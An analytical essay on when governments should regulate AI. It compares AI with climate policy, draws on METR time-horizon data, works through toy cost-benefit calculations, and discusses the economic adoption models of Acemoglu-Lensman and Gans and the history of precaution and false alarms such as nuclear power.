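Time horizons measure AI models' skill at well-defined tasks with checkable answers, not how dangerous the models are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's workday, because real jobs depend on context and other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the chart implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found in its own.

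Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, 2026) reran the calculation in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A government can therefore be fairly confident that AI is improving very fast at checkable work, but much less confident about what it could do in a real office or a real attack.

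Testing AI is fast too. METR needs a week or two to evaluate a new model, whereas the climate experiment that van Wijnbergen and Willems proposed would take about 15 years. But results on AI go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. The 27 hours reported in November, on different tasks, is close to her January forecast.

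AI companies also control much of the evidence, whereas Exxon could buy advertisements about the climate but could not stop anyone from measuring carbon dioxide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment's main conclusion as being that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers.

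The speed of AI progress favours early action, because a government that moves slowly may be relying on evidence about last year's models. AI systems can be tested quickly, but that is a reason to wait only if governments can see the results.

### What nobody can take back, and what gets harder later

Much of what people do with AI is easier to reverse than emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, and they could have stayed off for longer. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, a government can often reasonably watch first and intervene later.

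A model's weights are the numbers that a developer sets during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once the weights have been published or stolen and people have copied them, no government can recall them. Schlesinger and Jiang found that a ten-year delay in cutting emissions did little harm because the gas builds up gradually. That reasoning fails if one release can do most of the damage, so the important deadline is the date of that release.

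Dependence on AI grows more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after teachers found that pupils were learning less. This resembles the lock-in that keeps coal plants and car-dependent suburbs going.

Late action on climate costs more, but it still helps, because every tonne of emissions avoided slightly reduces warming. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes cases where late action may help much less. Closing a border can keep a disease out in the first weeks but may achieve little after the disease has spread, although officials know much more by then. The case for strong intervention can therefore get weaker as the evidence gets better. Kolt and his co-authors think the same could happen with AI if failures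 spread through connected systems.

Computing thresholds are an example of a rule that gets harder to enforce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given model needs. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the threshold in SB 1047, would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, and many more organisations could afford to train it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and some researchers want them to revise it every couple of months.

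Some parts of reducing AI risks may get easier with time. Developers replace their chips every few years, while a coal plant can run for forty, so AI companies are less tied to their existing equipment than power companies are. Researchers may also find better ways to control models, in which case a government that waited would save money, as late buyers of solar panels did. But somebody has to pay for that research first, just as early buyers of solar panels funded the improvements that lowered prices.

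### Lost benefits and the number of players

Emission limits in 1992 would mainly have made energy more expensive, whereas limits on AI could hold back medicine, science and productivity throughout the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in the United States. If a technology adds one point to annual growth, postponing it by a year leaves output about 1 per cent lower in every later year. For comparison, White House economists estimated in 2014 that 3°C of warming instead of 2°C would cause additional annual damage equal to 0.9 per cent of world output.

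A broad delay to AI would therefore be a serious mistake if the danger turned out to be small. This is one of the best arguments for waiting to regulate, but it applies to rules that stop people from using AI. A rule on how developers test their next model before releasing it does not prevent a hospital from using the current one.

AI involves fewer participants than climate, which favours acting early. Nearly 200 countries take part in the climate talks, whereas a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they depend on a concentrated supply chain for their chips. Scholefield and colleagues list this concentration as a practical advantage, because inspectors can find and count chips. The need for wide participation is therefore a weaker excuse for delay than it was for climate. As training gets cheaper, more developers will probably reach the same level, so an agreement will need more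 signatures.

An agreement on frontier AI would need fewer participants than one on climate, but each has more to lose. A country that limits its emissions on its own may lose some steelworks, while one that limits frontier AI on its own may fear falling behind a military rival. Even a small group will not agree easily if its members believe that whoever is first wins. Having few participants makes an agreement easier to monitor, but that helps only once governments want one.

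### A disputed danger without a tested remedy

In 1990 the IPCC's scientists were certain that rising greenhouse gas concentrations would warm the surface. Researchers have no such agreement about AI catastrophes. Even Scholefield and colleagues, who want a treaty, accept that experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, or how soon it could happen. How AI would cause harm is also clearer in some cases than in others. It is easy to see how a model that finds flaws in software could help a criminal, but a loss of control depends on how systems that nobody has built yet would behave.

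Uncertainty about what causes AI risks supports waiting before adopting substantive regulation, since a rule aimed at the wrong cause can be expensive and prevent nothing. It is a weaker argument against acting at all. The American ban on CFC aerosols also rested on a hypothesis, and it was useful because it was cheap and targeted the right chemicals.

The lack of a remedy seems a more serious difference. In 1992 governments knew that burning less fossil fuel would reduce warming, and they argued about the cost. The AI equivalent, stopping the training of more capable models, would probably work if everyone complied, but it would also give up the benefits of those models. Milder rules depend on tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make these tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a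 question can change the result, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

A positive result is also hard to interpret, because a model that can answer questions about dangerous biology might still be of little use to a beginner trying to make a weapon. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to help anyone make one. AI is not yet much help with designing better tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came closer to producing useful ones than those of a year ago.

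Without better tests, governments could pass strict AI rules, enforce them fully and still fail to prevent the harm. A cap on emissions could hardly have failed in this way. But later AI rules would have the same problem unless researchers used the delay to develop those tests.

### Acting or waiting, with numbers for AI

The simple example of acting or waiting can include some of these differences. Suppose that severe harm from AI would cost 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening if governments do nothing. If the evidence comes first, late action and the damage already done cost 20. Let h be the chance that the harm comes before the evidence. The expected cost of waiting is

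$$0.1\,[\,20(1-h)+100h\,]=2+8h$$

Since nobody has a tested remedy, give an early rule an even chance of working. A government whose rule fails is no better off than one that waited. The rule costs K, and the government has spent this for nothing if the danger was never real. Acting early is then the cheaper choice if

$$K<\tfrac12(2+8h)=1+4h$$

The table gives the expected cost of acting for three rules, which could range from modest testing requirements to a long halt.

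| Chance that harm comes first | Waiting | Rule that costs 1 | Rule that costs 4 | Rule that costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.4 (act) | 5.4 (wait) | 11.4 (wait) |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 (act) | 7.0 (wait) | 13.0 (wait) |
| 90% | 9.2 | 5.6 (act) | 8.6 (act) | 14.6 (wait) |

If the chance of severe harm is 10 per cent, the rule that costs 4 becomes worth adopting once h, the chance that harm comes first, passes 75 per cent. With a remedy that was sure to work, that threshold would be 25 per cent, so the lack of one matters a great deal. The rule that costs 10 is not worth adopting at any value of h. If the chance of severe harm were 30 per cent, that rule would become worthwhile once h passed 58 per cent. If the chance were only 1 per cent, even the cheapest rule in the table would cost more than it saved.

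Rules can be worth having even if they don't directly prevent harm. Suppose incident reports and outside testing reduce h from 50 to 30 per cent. The expected cost of waiting then falls from 6 to 4.4, so the government should be willing to pay up to 1.6 for them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend preparation for a similar reason, to keep governments' choices open until they know more.

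All these numbers are invented, and no one can measure h today. The example is still useful because it separates two disagreements, one about whether there will be a clear warning and one about how great the danger is. People can support the cheap rule whether or not they expect a clear warning, but supporting the expensive one also requires a high estimate of the danger.

### Two economic models that give opposite advice

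Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, built one of the first formal models of how fast a society should adopt a technology such as AI. In their model, the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster, but it may have disastrous uses, and a disaster does more damage the more powerful the technology has become. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

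People in this model learn simply by living through more years without a disaster, however few sectors use the new technology. If they start with a probability μ₀ that there will be a disaster, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then after t uneventful years the probability is

$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}{1-\mu_0+\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability that the new technology will cause a disaster, and assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If none has happened, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. In their model, the best policy is to let the safest sectors adopt first and add riskier ones as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years in their example, where the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

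If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly because the permanent damage it could do grows with it. In the model, a loss that grows at rate g and lasts forever counts as 1/(0.04 − g) times its present size, where 4 per cent is the discount rate. That is about 71 times at a growth rate of 2.6 per cent and 500 times at 3.8 per cent. Delay matters less because most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

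The 40 or 60 years depend heavily on the model's assumptions and are not a recommendation. The factor of 500 comes from a growth rate that almost equals the discount rate. The model also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching brings no gain at first. At the lower growth rate, the model's formula delays adoption by about 18 years even in the safest sector. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their more durable finding is that companies adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. They suggest keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time while leaving other sectors free to use it.

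Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected to how people learn in that model. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that harm becomes visible only when people use AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is x. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs as examples of harms that are hard to study in a laboratory.

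Let b be the benefit from using AI for one period, d the damage if it is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. Without learning, a government should allow AI if μ is below b/d. If it can learn from use and reverse its decision, it should allow full use immediately as long as

$$\mu\le\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, the limit rises from 25 to 39 per cent. Between those two figures, the government accepts an expected loss in the first period because it will then learn whether to continue.

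The next table uses the same numbers and adds the case in which nobody can stop using AI after starting. In the laboratory column, researchers have an even chance of discovering a real harm before the second period. (Some formulas in Gans's 2024 draft contain slips of algebra, so these figures come directly from the payoffs in the model.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | Laboratory tests, permanent use | Learning from use, permanent use | Learning from use, reversible use |
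|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone starts now | Everyone starts now | Everyone starts now |
| 20% | Nobody starts yet | 69% start now | Everyone starts now |
| 27% | Nobody starts yet | 45% start now | Everyone starts now |
| 35% | Nobody starts yet | Nobody starts | Everyone starts now |

At a risk of 27 per cent, the advice ranges from no use of the technology to universal use, even though the benefit and the damage are the same in every case. The economists therefore disagree about where evidence comes from and whether people can stop using the technology.

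Each assumption is right for some harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI model helps someone break into a computer network, but they have to observe schools to learn how years of doing homework with AI affect pupils. Gans's argument fails for a catastrophe that comes without warning, because a planner who learns of it only when it happens cannot reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is also doubtful, since years without harm provide little evidence about the risk if nobody is testing or using the technology. They mention learning from early use as a subject for future work. Neither economic model includes rival countries, and both deal with the use of AI, so they give little guidance on whether a company should train a more powerful system.

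The economists' practical recommendations are closer to one another than their models are. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. A trial produces evidence from real use without exposing everyone. In another paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. But liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, so it is a poor safeguard against the largest harms.

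### The warnings that people forget

People who argue for early action on AI cite tobacco, asbestos and climate change. In each case the warnings proved right, which is why people remember them. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about new technologies and 20 come true. A historian who studies only those 20 will conclude that governments should always have acted sooner, without learning what would have been lost by acting on the other 80.

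The best-known collection of early-warning cases, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, consists mostly of cases where people ignored a warning, Hansen and Tickner say in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. For the first report, in 2001, the agency looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary but found no examples strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency acknowledged the gap and commissioned a chapter on false alarms for the second report.

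Nuclear power is probably the most serious counterexample. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* found that growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed after the 1986 accident, mainly because construction took longer in democracies. As a result, countries burned more coal and kept older, less safe reactors running, so the caution partly undermined the safety it was meant to improve.

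Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports the economists' estimates that the world built 389 fewer plants over 38 years than the earlier trend implied, and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution. Each additional plant could have saved more than 800,000 years of life. If a nuclear accident killed 100,000 people and took 40 years from each, a deliberately high assumption, the loss would be 4 million years of life. The missing plants would have had to cause about 80 such accidents before the slowdown saved more years of life than it took.

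The size of this estimate is open to serious doubt. It assumes that construction would have continued on its earlier trend, but American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* disputes that the accident caused the industry's decline. It also cites a 2010 US National Research Council study, which found that replacing the country's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of early deaths a year. If "thousands" means 5,000 and each victim loses ten years, a reactor saves about 19,000 years of life over 40 years, roughly a fortieth of the earlier estimate.

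Part of the gap is legitimate, because a plant can have several reactors and because coal plants in other countries and earlier decades were often dirtier than American ones in 2005. But at the lower figure, the 389 plants that were never built would have saved about 7 million years of life, and two very bad accidents would have cancelled that gain. Slowing nuclear power still looks like a mistake, because two disasters on that scale seem unlikely, but the mistake may have been much smaller than one would think based on the headline number.

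Nuclear power is also an awkward example for people who want to wait for evidence on AI. Governments and the public became stricter about it after an accident, so the case shows the harm from strict rules rather than early ones. The nuclear slowdown was stronger in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves, which the economists take as a sign that energy companies influenced policy. Fossil-fuel companies, which resisted limits on their own emissions, may thus have benefited from excessive caution about a competitor. AI companies could likewise support rules that mainly hurt their rivals.

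Defenders of precaution reply that false alarms are rare. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that the study had used questionable criteria to count many highly uncertain risks as real. Even if every case was judged correctly, the cases came from critics' complaints, so the study cannot show how often precaution goes wrong in general. It also defines a false alarm as a response to a minor or non-existent risk. Radiation is a real danger, so nuclear power would not count as a false alarm, even if the response to it killed more people than it saved.

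A better reply is that early action can be worthwhile even if most warnings are wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 warnings are true, and ignoring each true one costs 100. Ignoring all the warnings then costs 2,000. Acting on all 100 at 10 each costs 1,000 and avoids that loss if the action works. At 30 each, acting costs 3,000, and governments would have done better to wait. The selection objection is therefore strongest against expensive rules, which are justified only if a high share of the warnings are true.

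Judging which warnings were true can take decades. By 1984, the official American forecast of ozone loss had fallen to about zero, so a study of false alarms published that year would probably have included the ban on CFC aerosols.
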